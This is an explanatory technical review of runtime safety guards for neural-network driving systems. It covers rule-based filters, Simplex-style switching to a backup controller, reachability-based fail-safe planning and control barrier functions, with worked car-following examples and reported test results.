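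*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) explores a different kind of guard, which becomes stricter when the driving network seems less reliable on the current input and more lenient when it seems more reliable. This could reduce false interventions. But it helps only if low confidence coincides with danger, and it gives up some of the independence from the driving network that makes a simple checker valuable.

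### Two early measures of danger

Researchers tested guards of this kind on neural networks before the standard existed. In 2019, Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, in *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*, used two simpler measures than the RSS distance. Time headway is the gap divided by the car's own speed, and time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing:

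$$t_{\text{headway}} = \frac{\text{gap}}{v} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{collision}} = \frac{\text{gap}}{v - v_a}$$

In the car-following case, the headway is 2.25 seconds and the time to collision is 4.5 seconds. Both measures are incomplete. Two cars travelling five metres apart at the same high speed have an infinite time to collision, because they will never collide if neither changes speed, but their headway shows that they are much too close. Headway does not reflect whether the car ahead is pulling away or standing still.

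The guard assigned a level of risk to each measure, and each level required a minimum amount of braking. The network produced a number from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle. The guard executed the lower of this number and the one for the required braking, so it changed the network's command only when the network was not braking hard enough.

Kuutti and colleagues trained two networks to follow another car, using two hours of simulated motorway driving in which the car ahead never braked hard. One network had three layers of 50 units. The other had a single layer of ten, which the researchers made deliberately weak so that the guard would need to intervene. They tested each for ten hours on roads with varying grip, with the car ahead making an emergency stop about once an hour. Without the guard, the small network crashed six times. It would begin to slow down, receive a combination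 of inputs it had never seen in training, and accelerate into the car ahead. With the guard, it did not crash. The guard changed 360 commands, lasting 14.4 seconds in total. After the researchers trained the small network further on those interventions, the guard changed only 198 commands in another ten hours.

The larger network neither crashed nor triggered the guard, which is good evidence that the guard does not intervene needlessly. However, the researchers had adjusted the risk levels to avoid crashes without unnecessary braking, and the simulator gave both the network and the guard exact measurements. The guard also prevented only six crashes, and on one occasion the guarded car came within 7.3 metres of the car ahead.

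Bombarda and colleagues ran a larger test on roads with one and three lanes. There were 210 crashes in 400 runs without the guard and one in 800 runs with some version of the guard. Those totals exaggerate the benefit, because 200 of the 210 crashes came from driving programs rewarded for crashing during training. The programs meant to drive properly crashed ten times without the guard and never with it. The one crash with the guard happened because the simulator reported only the four nearest vehicles ahead, so information about a car in the same lane arrived too late.

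### A rule-based guard on a current driving network

These early networks received a few clean numbers about the car in front. Current ones use cameras and other sensors to drive in city traffic, and they do worse in unfamiliar scenes, a weakness that rules might correct. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests for this weakness in the CARLA simulator with 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair contains a hazard of a kind that networks meet in training, and the other has the same road and traffic but something unfamiliar in the scene, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. On average, the success rates of seven driving networks were 22.8% lower on the unfamiliar routes. When a wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it, the scores of the four best networks fell from nearly 100 to zero.

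Some of these failures happened even though the system perceived the scene correctly. On a completely blocked road, a network called TransFuser++ detected a vehicle in its way but still planned to drive on at full speed. A simple rule about stopping distances would have rejected that plan.

A comparison between two planners that received exact positions from the simulator supports the same conclusion. On unfamiliar routes, the success rate of PlanT 2.0, a neural network, fell from 85% to 58%, while the rate for a planner made of hand-written rules fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%. But Gerstenecker and colleagues knew about the new scenes and had extended the rules to cover them.

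*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, August 2026) describes a guard that applies such rules to TransFuser v6, a later version of the same network. "Neuro-symbolic" means combining a neural network with explicit rules. The researchers left the network unchanged and placed the guard between its final command and the vehicle.

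The guard takes four things from the network and its sensors:

- detected objects, with their position, type and the network's confidence;
- a map of the surroundings as seen from above;
- radar measurements of distance and speed;
- the waypoints of the path that the network plans to follow.

The first two come from the network's own perception, so the guard can repeat some of its mistakes.

A command consists of a steering value and a number $u$ between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full throttle). Four of the rules set an upper limit on $u$, and the fifth limits the steering.

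**Obstacles on the planned path.** The guard draws a corridor around the waypoints and ignores everything outside it. This way it does not brake for parked cars at the kerb or for oncoming traffic on a bend. If the path swerves round an obstacle, the corridor becomes narrower, so that the guard does not block the manoeuvre. Inside the corridor, one check uses the camera's detections and takes their speed from the radar. Another uses the radar alone and reacts to any solid object, whatever it is. The stricter result counts. The guard then calculates a stopping distance much like the one in RSS:

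$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_a^2}{2B} + v\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the delay before the brakes act. For an obstacle coming towards the car, the guard uses the closing speed instead and assumes the obstacle will not brake. It reduces $u$ if the gap is too short, brakes harder in an emergency, and still accounts for an obstacle that briefly disappears from view. It blocks all throttle whenever something in the corridor is not clearly pulling away.

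**Speed limit.** The guard reduces the throttle above the urban limit and brakes gently if necessary.

**Red lights.** For a stop line at distance $d$, the highest speed from which the car can still stop is $\sqrt{2bd}$. The limit on the command is

$$u \le \frac{\sqrt{2bd} - v}{c}$$

where $c$ converts a difference in speed into a pedal value. Suppose the line is 27 metres away and the car can brake at 6 m/s². The highest safe speed is then 18 m/s. At 20 m/s, and with $c$ set to 10 m/s, the limit is −0.2, which means braking at a fifth of full strength. When the network is unsure whether the light is red, the limit is milder.

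**Pedestrians.** The same calculation applies to a person who is on the crossing or about to enter it, with a worst-case closing speed.

**Steering.** This rule is a fixed limit on sideways acceleration, like those in the UN regulations.

The guard then executes the allowed command nearest to the proposed one. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x \in C} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2$$

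where $x_0$ is the proposed command and $C$ the set of commands that every rule allows. Because each rule limits either the pedals or the steering and never a combination of them, the solution is simple. The guard reduces $u$ to the lowest of the four limits and the steering to its own limit. For the pedals, this is the same operation that Kuutti and colleagues used. It makes each intervention easy to trace, but it also means that the guard can never speed up or swerve to avoid a crash.

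In the car-following case, this guard is stricter than RSS about acceleration but would start braking later. If the planned path reaches as far as the slower car, the guard replaces the proposed acceleration with zero, because the car ahead is not pulling away. With the values used before, its safe distance is 37.1 metres, compared with 40.75 metres under RSS, because it assumes that the following car will not accelerate during the delay.

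Patiño Idarraga and colleagues emphasise that they derived the rules from physics rather than tuning them by trial and error. That is true of the formulas, though someone still had to choose the corridor's width and the value of $c$. Even so, the rules differ from those of a purely tuned guard. In *Timed Rule-Based Supervision of an End-to-End Autonomous Parking Policy*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for the particular mistakes that a parking network made in one simulated car park. Successful attempts rose from 327 to 375 out of 384. But the guard had 16 hand-chosen values, including the map coordinate of the car park's edge, so it would need new settings elsewhere.

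### What the guard changed

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested their guard on both halves of Fail2Drive and ran every route three times. The success rate is the share of drives that reach the end without a serious failure. The driving score measures progress along the route and deducts points for each violation.

| | Familiar: success | Familiar: driving score | Unfamiliar: success | Unfamiliar: driving score |
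|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without guard | 93.3% | 90.2 | 70.7% | 79.5 |
| With guard | 92.3% | 86.7 | 81.3% | 80.0 |

On unfamiliar routes, the guard turned a failure into a success in about one drive in ten. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0% (from 19 to nine in 300 drives), with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, and with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. In one example, the radar check stopped the car in front of a painted wall that the network had mistaken for open road.

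The car also drove too slowly on 92.0% of routes, up from 72.3%. Timeouts, where the car fails to finish in the time allowed, rose by five to eight percentage points.

The comparison is not fully controlled, because the results without the guard come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, while the researchers ran the guarded version themselves. Both versions used the same network weights, but some of the difference could come from variation between runs. The ten-point change in the success rate is probably too large to be explained by that variation alone. The one-point loss on familiar routes amounts to only three drives and could easily be chance.

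The losses in familiar scenes are clearer on a second benchmark, Bench2Drive, where the success rate fell from 99.0% without the guard to 94.8% with it, so about five times as many routes failed. The researchers describe the network's competence as largely preserved, which is a fair description of the average but not of the rise in failures.

Whether the guard is worth having therefore depends partly on how often a car meets something unfamiliar. If all failures count equally, the Fail2Drive results suggest that the guard is worth having once about one hazard in twelve is unfamiliar. Using the loss from Bench2Drive instead raises that threshold to more than one in four. But some failures are worse than others, and the researchers base their main argument about their results on this difference.

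### Does the driving score hide the benefit?

On unfamiliar routes, the guard raised the success rate by 15% in relative terms and the driving score by only 0.6%. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues attribute the gap to how the driving score is calculated. If a benchmark multiplies the score by 0.6 after a collision, a car that finishes the route but hits a parked van gets 60 points, the same as one that drives 60% of the way and then waits behind an obstacle until time runs out. A guard that turns the first outcome into the second prevents a crash without changing the score. The researchers conclude that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome.

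The collision figures, which don't depend on any formula for combining violations, support rules that depend on the scene. They fell by almost half overall, while the driving score hardly changed.

However, the success rate has the opposite fault. With the guard, 92.0% of drives on unfamiliar routes were too slow at some point and 81.3% succeeded, so at least 73% must have been both. Slow driving evidently does not count against success, so the success rate, which improved greatly, leaves out most of the guard's downside. The researchers prefer the harmonic mean of the two measures, which rose from 74.8 to 80.6, the highest of any learned system on the leaderboard. But each measure mixes safety with progress, so their average does too.

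The argument also doesn't help with familiar scenes, where the success rate and the driving score both fell. And a benchmark has to count delay, because otherwise a guard that never let the car move would get a perfect result. Reporting collisions and lost time separately would be more informative, and would let readers decide how much waiting a prevented collision is worth. On those separate measures, this guard prevented 12 collisions per 100 unfamiliar routes, but caused five to eight more timeouts and a good deal of slow driving.

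Some of those timeouts come from a limit of the approach. In one test drive, the network planned a path into the oncoming lane. No forward movement was acceptable, so the guard stopped the car, and it stayed there until time ran out. *ROSE-Drive* (November 2026), a driving system, also checks its final command against traffic rules and possible contacts, and relies on braking and speed restrictions to override the network. Rules like these can stop the vehicle when a command is bad, but they can't produce a better plan, which requires a second controller that can drive.

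## The case for switching to a trusted backup controller

Supporters of switching give the guard a trusted backup controller and leave the driving network's commands unedited. The network stays in charge as long as the backup could still avoid a crash. If the network's next command would put the car in a situation where the backup could no longer avoid one, the backup takes over completely.

Advocates of switching object that if a guard edits the network's commands, for example by halving the throttle and trimming the steering, the car may follow a path that the network did not plan and the backup would not have produced. A guard that switches passes on the network's command unchanged if the backup could still avoid a crash afterwards, and otherwise uses the backup's command. Engineers then have to verify the backup and the switch, but not the network.

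### Two controllers and a switch

This design is called the Simplex architecture, and its best-known description is computer scientist Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to replace control software on running systems.

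A Simplex system has an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple backup controller that engineers can verify, and a rule for switching between them. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, compare it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in.

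In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose you have a fast program that you can't verify and a slow one that you can. You let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change any items. You then check in a single pass that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, you use the slow one, so the output is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

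Driving is a harder case than sorting because nobody can check that a steering command is "correct" the way they can check that a list is sorted. Sha proposes that the guard check only whether the system would still be in a recoverable state. The guard rejects any command that might take the system out of such a state and gives every other command "the benefit of doubt".

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which were simpler and had been in use for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft is supposed to stay within the range where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

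For such a system to be safe, Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the advanced controller cannot corrupt the backup, that the backup always runs in time, and that it works correctly despite all the faults the designers have allowed for. Engineers must rework the switching rule for each application, because what a backup can handle depends on the vehicle and its surroundings.

### The slower car, and when to switch back

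In the car-following case, the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, 45 metres behind a car moving at 10 m/s. Suppose the guard checks commands ten times a second and the backup brakes at 6 m/s². The guard has to calculate what would happen if the vehicle accelerated at the proposed 1 m/s² for 0.1 seconds and the backup then took over, while the car ahead braked at 8 m/s² from the start.

In those 0.1 seconds, the self-driving car travels 2.0 metres and reaches 20.1 m/s. Braking from that speed takes another 33.7 metres:

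$$20(0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1)(0.1)^2 + \frac{20.1^2}{2(6)} = 35.7 \text{ metres}$$

The car ahead needs 6.25 metres to stop, so the self-driving car has 45 + 6.25 = 51.25 metres in which to stop. The command passes with 15.6 metres to spare. If the brakes took 0.3 seconds to act, the self-driving car would need about six metres more, and the command would still pass.

The answer changes if the network keeps accelerating and the car ahead keeps its speed:

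| Time | Own speed | Distance needed | Distance available | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20.0 m/s | 35.7 m | 51.25 m | passes |
| 0.5 s | 20.5 m/s | 37.4 m | 46.1 m | passes |
| 1.0 s | 21.0 m/s | 39.2 m | 40.75 m | passes |
| 1.2 s | 21.2 m/s | 39.9 m | 38.5 m | rejected |

The RSS rule would have blocked the command after 0.3 seconds, because it allowed for half a second of stronger acceleration before the brakes came on. This guard waits until 1.2 seconds, when the backup has about one metre to spare. The network gets more freedom, but the takeover is more abrupt, and a small error in the measured gap could use up that metre.

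The guard also needs a rule for when to return control to the network. If it returned control as soon as the network's command passed again, the car would lurch back and forth several times a second, as the backup braked for 0.2 seconds, the network accelerated for 0.1 seconds, and the backup had to brake again.

Musau and colleagues prevent this rapid switching with a waiting period. After a switch, the network gets control back only once its proposals have been safe for 25 control periods, which was 1.25 seconds in their experiments. In the example, a wait of that length would keep the backup braking for almost 1.5 seconds, until the car had slowed to about 12.5 m/s. The drawback is a hard slowdown for passengers and anyone driving close behind.

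### Every position a road user could reach

The calculation above was easy because the car ahead could only brake in a straight line. In a city, other road users may turn, change lanes or step off the kerb, and the guard has to determine whether the backup could handle any of these movements. Reachability analysis computes every position a road user could occupy at each future moment, given limits on how it can move.

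Suppose the car ahead in the earlier example can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². After one second, it will be between 6 and 11 metres further along the road. After three seconds, it could have stopped after 6.25 metres or travelled as far as 39. The range of possible positions has grown from 5 metres to almost 33, and it also spreads sideways if the car can change lanes.

The guard computes the areas that everyone nearby could occupy, and does the same for its own car, whose movements are also slightly uncertain. If the car's area never overlaps with the others, no crash is possible within the assumed limits. Althoff and Dolan (2014) demonstrated this in test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University, reported in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*.

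For realistic vehicle models, nobody can compute the exact areas that vehicles could reach, so programs compute larger areas that are sure to contain them. *The accident preventers* (2020), a statement from the Technical University of Munich, explains that its researchers use simplified road users that can move more freely than real ones. This makes the calculation fast, and any errors cause unnecessary interventions rather than missed ones, as long as the assumed limits on movement are right.

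The drawback is that the area someone could reach grows quickly with time. If a guard rejected every plan that crossed an area someone could reach within five seconds, a car could hardly move in traffic.

### A plan with an emergency manoeuvre attached

Researchers in Munich found a way round this. The network's plan does not have to be safe for its whole length. Its first stretch has to be safe, and there has to be an emergency manoeuvre that could follow it. Magdici and Althoff, in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, built an early planner of this kind, which always kept an emergency stop available. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe a version that checks the plans of any other planner, including a neural network. In each planning cycle, it works like this:

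1. The planner proposes a path, usually one based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The guard computes all the positions that others could reach without breaking traffic law.
3. It finds the last moment on the path at which an escape is still certain to exist. Pek and Althoff call this the time-to-react.
4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory, meaning an emergency manoeuvre that avoids all the areas from step 2. It tries braking in the lane first and swerving into a neighbouring lane second.
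5. If it finds one, the car may follow the new path, with the manoeuvre stored for later. If not, the car continues on the last path that passed, including the emergency manoeuvre at its end.

The proof that the car stays safe is the earlier step-by-step argument for recoverable states, starting with the car at a standstill. The guard computes each fallback before the car needs it, so the car stays safe even if the guard fails to find a new one in time.

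A five-second manoeuvre is no use if it leaves the car speeding towards a wall, so it must end in what Pek and Althoff call an invariably safe state, one from which the car can avoid crashes indefinitely. The car could, for example, be stopped in a suitable place or following another car at a safe distance.

Their safe distance for braking has the same form as the one in the neuro-symbolic guard from the previous section. They add a distance for swerving. With $w$ the sideways distance into the next lane, $a_{\text{lat}}$ the strongest sideways acceleration and $\delta$ the delay of the steering, the swerve takes

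$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2w}{a_{\text{lat}}}} + \delta$$

The gap must be at least $vt$ minus the distance the car ahead covers in that time while braking hard. In their tests, Pek and Althoff limited the car's braking to 4 m/s², assumed 5 m/s² for other vehicles, and set both delays to 0.3 seconds. With these values, braking in the car-following case would need a gap of 46 metres, one metre more than the car has. Swerving 3.5 metres at up to 8 m/s² would take about 1.2 seconds and need a gap of only 16 metres. A backup that can steer can therefore wait much longer before taking over, provided the next lane is free.

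Pek and Althoff argue that RSS can't give strong guarantees because it assumes that other drivers follow common-sense rules, which they may not. Their own guarantee has a similar limit, since it covers only legal behaviour by others. If someone pulls out illegally, the car may still crash, and the proof then establishes that the other driver broke the law. The prediction can adjust when a particular road user misbehaves, but it still depends on its settings. In the tests, the guard assumed that pedestrians moved at no more than 2 m/s, but a running child is faster.

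### Drives with a BMW, and Munich traffic

Pek and Althoff made 127 test drives with a BMW 7 Series and report that the car remained safe in all of them. To show that the guard does not depend on a good planner, they wrote a deliberately bad one, which chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. In one drive, the planner accelerated to about 10 m/s without reacting to a foam car they had put in the lane. After seven seconds, the emergency manoeuvre began, and the BMW stopped directly in front of the foam car.

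In another drive, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the BMW reached a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s² as it swerved around a foam pedestrian. This was the highest in any of the drives and well above the 3 m/s² that UN rules allow for ordinary lane keeping. Checking a plan took 13, 26 and 23 milliseconds in these three drives, fast enough to repeat many times a second.

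These drives show that a real car can carry out the manoeuvres. They can't show how often the guard would interfere in normal driving, so Pek and Althoff also recorded four drives by a human on a 17-kilometre route between Unterschleißheim and Munich in afternoon commuter traffic. Afterwards, they ran the guard on the recordings as if the driver's inputs were a network's plan. They report the drive with the most interventions. Of 6,157 checks, 6,056 passed and 101 failed, or 1.64%. They then looked at each failure by hand:

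| Reason the check failed | Number | Pek and Althoff's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly on the road | 3 | justified |
| Guard did not know the right-of-way rules | 33 | unjustified |
| Software failed to find an existing manoeuvre | 14 | unjustified |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | unjustified |

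A car makes several checks a second, so at a rate of 1.64% the guard failed a check roughly once every 14 seconds, over drives that averaged 23 minutes. The failures came in clusters, and all seven in the last row were from one situation. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff think passengers would not have noticed it immediately, which seems optimistic for such a large loss of speed.

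The "justified" category is also generous, because it covers situations that were unsafe in principle, whether or not a crash would have followed. Drivers often follow too closely without crashing, so many of the 47 justified interventions probably overrode commands that would have done no harm. However, programming the right-of-way rules is an obvious remedy for the largest group of unjustified interventions.

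Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff published a study of the approach in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. According to TUM, their software looks three to six seconds ahead, and they tested it in a virtual environment built from data that an autonomous vehicle collected in Munich. Althoff reported that it prevented accidents without making the car drive any worse. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, Benjamin Heydecker of University College London described its scope more cautiously, saying it ensured collision-free travel "in certain specified road and traffic environments".

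### Switching away from a learned controller

The BMW's bad planner was a stand-in for a neural network. *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses a real one. Its system, Simplex-Drive, has an advanced controller that learned to drive by trial and error. The backup controller picks a velocity outside the velocity obstacles, the set of speeds and directions that would lead to a collision with another road user. The basic form of this method assumes that others keep their present course, so in the car-following case it rules out every speed above 10 m/s unless the car changes lanes.

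Chen and colleagues proved the whole system correct, including the switch. In simulated lane changes in dense traffic, the system always stayed safe without driving worse, even when the learned controller strayed towards danger. This is the result supporters of Simplex hope for, although a simulation can easily satisfy the proof's assumptions.

Musau and colleagues ran four learned controllers on the F1TENTH (or F1/10), a physical one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner and a camera. The controllers steered in turn, while a separate program held the speed constant. The learned controllers ranged from a single table of weights to a camera-based network with 1.6 million parameters.

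Twenty times a second, the guard computed where the car could be during the next second if the steering stayed the same. It had 25 milliseconds for this in the standard setting. It started with a rough estimate made of boxes, then used any remaining time to repeat the calculation with smaller steps. If a box touched a wall or a traffic cone, a simple program that steers towards gaps took over.

In 1,440 simulated runs of up to a minute each, with six cones placed at random on the track, the car crashed 93 times. Of these collisions, 53 happened at the highest speed, 1.5 m/s, with the two controllers that had learned by imitation. Looking one second ahead was not always enough to avoid a crash, because the simulated tyres had less suitable grip settings than the real ones. Musau and colleagues eliminated the collisions in later runs by looking further ahead.

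The real car had no collisions in 80 runs, but the track had no cones and the top speed was 1 m/s. The learned controllers were in charge for only 9% to 26% of the time on average, depending on the controller and settings. In simulation without cones, the best of them drove 95% of the time at the same speed. The real track was mostly less than a metre wide, and a car that holds its steering for a second on such a track will usually be heading for a wall. Because the backup did most of the driving, the 80 runs are better evidence for the backup than for the switch.

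Unlike the Munich design, the F1TENTH guard checks only whether the present command, continued for a second, could lead to a crash, and not whether the backup could still prevent one. It can therefore switch when there is plenty of time left, or when it is already too late. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify the backup and that the car could enter a state in which a crash is inevitable. They have a proof for the reachability calculation, but not for the complete system. The calculation averaged 5 to 11 milliseconds on a small onboard computer. A longer study, *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), adds moving opponents, whose reachable areas the guard must also keep the car out of.

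### NVIDIA's two driving stacks

In January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a design for production cars that resembles Simplex at the CES trade show (transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*). The design has two driving stacks, each a complete set of driving software. The first is an end-to-end network that learned from human driving. Huang said that nobody could know it was perfectly safe without driving it forever, so NVIDIA runs a second, conventional stack beside it. The company designed the second stack to be fully traceable and worked on it for roughly five to seven years.

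A component that Huang called a "policy and safety evaluator" lets the network drive if its confidence that the network can do so safely in the present situation is very high, and otherwise gives control to the conventional stack.

The Mercedes-Benz CLA is the first car to have the system. NVIDIA says on its blog that the network handles "core driving" and the conventional stack adds redundancy and safety guardrails. It classes the system as level 2, so the driver must supervise and is the last fallback. eeNews Europe's *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA launch autonomous S-Class* reports the same pair of stacks in a level 4 car, which must operate without a supervising driver.

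Huang called the network Alpamayo, but the car probably runs a smaller relative of the published model. NVIDIA (2026) said in a press release that the Alpamayo models are "teacher models" from which developers can produce networks small enough for a vehicle, and are not meant to run in one directly.

NVIDIA left the most important part, the switching rule, unexplained in the talk and in both announcements. It did not give

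- how the evaluator measures confidence, or whether it is itself a neural network;
- whether it checks that the conventional stack could still avoid a crash;
- how long it waits before giving control back to the network;
- whether the two stacks share software for interpreting the sensors;
- how often the conventional stack takes over, or how many crashes this prevents.

RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), a second-hand account, reports that the car picks the safer and more comfortable of two paths, and that according to NVIDIA's Sarah Tariq this is usually the network's. This suggests a different rule from checking that a backup can still rescue the car.

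A Simplex guarantee depends on that check. An evaluator that relies on confidence alone may hand over too late for any backup to help. Huang was speaking to a general audience, so the real evaluator may well do more than he described. But until NVIDIA publishes the switching rule, nobody outside the company can tell whether the design offers a guarantee. Huang also said that every line of code in the system was safety certified, which is useful evidence against software faults but doesn't show that the evaluator chooses correctly.

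NVIDIA's backup is also much more complex than the controller Sha had in mind. A program that brakes to a stop in its lane may be short enough to verify completely, but one that can drive through a city has to recognise junctions, predict other road users and plan a route between them. Such a backup can keep driving when the network can't, which matters wherever stopping would be dangerous. But it takes years to build, and it shares much of what makes the network hard to verify, especially the need to interpret a busy street.

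## The case for the smallest correction that keeps the car recoverable

In the car-following case, the backup controller leaves the network's commands unchanged for 1.2 seconds and then brakes hard. Supporters of the smallest correction think such abrupt takeovers are mostly avoidable, because a guard that eased off the throttle a second earlier would not need to brake so hard. They want a guard to change each command only as much as safety requires, and to start early enough for the change to be small.

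Supporters of small corrections also want to keep the good parts of a command. If the driving network is steering neatly round a parked van but going slightly too fast, switching to the backup controller discards both the steering and the speed. A small correction would reduce the speed and leave the steering alone.

Princeton AI Lab's *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn’t Drive You Off the Track* describes a guard for human drivers that deviates as little as possible from what the driver intends. To avoid "automation surprise", the guard intervenes early and lightly, using more force only when necessary.

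Engineers have two main ways to work out how much correction is needed for safety. They can use a formula for the safety margin, written in advance, or compute a new escape plan many times a second.

### A safety margin that may shrink only slowly

A control barrier function is a formula that turns the car's state into a single number, $h$, which is positive when the car is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. When the car is following another, $h$ could be the gap between them minus a safe distance, in metres.

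The guard has to keep $h$ from falling below zero. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the mathematics to a result by Nagumo from the 1940s: a system stays in the safe region if $h$ never falls while it is at zero. A guard that followed only this rule would do nothing until the car reached the edge of that region, and would then have to act abruptly. Some later methods did not allow $h$ to fall at all, which is far too strict. With the formula for $h$ used below, a car travelling at 20 m/s would have to brake at 5.6 m/s² if a car 300 metres ahead were travelling at 10 m/s.

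Control barrier functions take a middle course. They let $h$ fall, but no faster than a set fraction of itself:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is the decay rate, which the engineer chooses. With a decay rate of 1 per second, a margin of 9 metres may shrink at up to 9 metres per second, and a margin of 1 metre at up to 1 metre per second. At zero, the margin must not shrink. A margin that starts at 9 metres will still be at least 3.3 metres after one second and 1.2 metres after two, and it never reaches zero.

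The condition also applies when the car is already outside the safe region. If $h$ is −2 metres, it has to rise by at least 2 metres per second, so the guard brings the car back. Ames and colleagues stress that this is useful in practice, because noise and model errors can push a real car out of a region that it should never leave in theory.

To find the smallest correction, the guard solves a small optimisation problem in every round:

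$$u^* = \arg\min_u \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - u_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

where $x$ is the state of the car, $u_0$ the proposed command and $u^*$ the executed one. Imagine every possible command as a point on a sheet of paper, with steering along one axis and acceleration along the other. For the vehicle models that Ames and colleagues consider, the condition is a straight line across the sheet, with allowed commands on one side. A proposed command on that side passes unchanged. Otherwise, the guard moves it by the shortest route to the line.

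If the command is just an acceleration, the guard executes the lower of the proposed value and the limit. The neuro-symbolic guard for TransFuser did the same with its pedal values, but here the limit depends on both the size of the margin and how fast it is shrinking.

Ames and colleagues also prove a converse result that, under some technical conditions, if any controller can keep the car in a given safe region, then a control barrier function exists for that region. Even so, a guard with a cautiously chosen decay rate changes many commands that would have caused no harm.

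### Braking gently for the slower car

Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, use a simple margin for following another car:

$$h = \text{gap} - 1.8v$$

The 1.8 seconds come from a rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be at least half the speed in km/h. At 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, the minimum distance is 36 metres. With a gap of 45 metres, $h$ is 45 − 36 = 9 metres.

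The gap is closing at 10 m/s, and accelerating also increases the distance the car needs. For an acceleration of $a$, the margin therefore changes at

$$\dot h = -10 - 1.8a$$

The network's command of 1 m/s² would make $h$ fall at 11.8 metres per second. A decay rate of 1 per second allows only 9, so the guard changes the command to the nearest one that meets the condition, which is braking at 0.56 m/s². With a decay rate of 0.5 per second, $h$ may fall at no more than 4.5 metres per second, so the car must brake at 3.06 m/s² or more.

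The more cautious setting produces the harsher correction because the example starts at 45 metres, by which point a guard with the lower decay rate would normally have been braking for some time. The last two columns of the table show what each setting does if the car approaches from further back and the network's commands would keep it at 20 m/s.

| Decay rate | Limit at a gap of 45 m | Gap at which braking begins | Hardest braking |
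|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per second | brake at 3.06 m/s² or more | 56 m | 1.9 m/s² |
| 1 per second | brake at 0.56 m/s² or more | 46 m | 2.7 m/s² |
| 2 per second | accelerate at 4.44 m/s² or less | 41 m | 3.4 m/s² |

In the example, with a decay rate of 1, the braking grows from 0.56 to about 2.7 m/s² over the first 1.2 seconds. It then fades as the car settles at 10 m/s, 18 metres behind the other car. Most passengers would take this for ordinary slowing in traffic.

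The backup check in the previous section allowed the same command because hard braking could still have prevented a crash. The barrier function also requires the car to stay 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead and to approach that distance gradually. Strictly speaking, its correction is a false intervention, because one more round of mild acceleration would have done no harm. Supporters accept many such interventions because each one is small.

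A guard that makes the smallest correction also preserves as much of a bad command as it can. If the network keeps commanding acceleration, the guard holds the car close to the minimum distance for as long as the mistake lasts. A switching guard would have taken control away from the network. *Stability Control for Real World Testing in Autonomous Racing* (2026) reports a similar limit for a stability system that protects a racing car against faulty commands. In simulation and experiments, the system made the car's controllers more robust, but performance still depended mainly on the underlying controller, and a poor controller gained little.

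### A lane-keeping filter on a test track

Steering needs a different margin. In *Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter*, Vörös, Li and colleagues (2025) built one for lane keeping and tested it on a real vehicle. They treat the car as a rectangle 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, in a lane 3.5 metres wide. The car is in its lane if all four corners are, which depends on its distance from the lane's centre and the direction it points.

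If you plot those two quantities against each other, the safe positions form a shape with four edges. Each edge marks where one corner of the car touches a line. A barrier function has to be smooth, so the researchers replaced this shape with the largest ellipse that fits inside a straight-edged version of it. Their $h$ is positive inside the ellipse.

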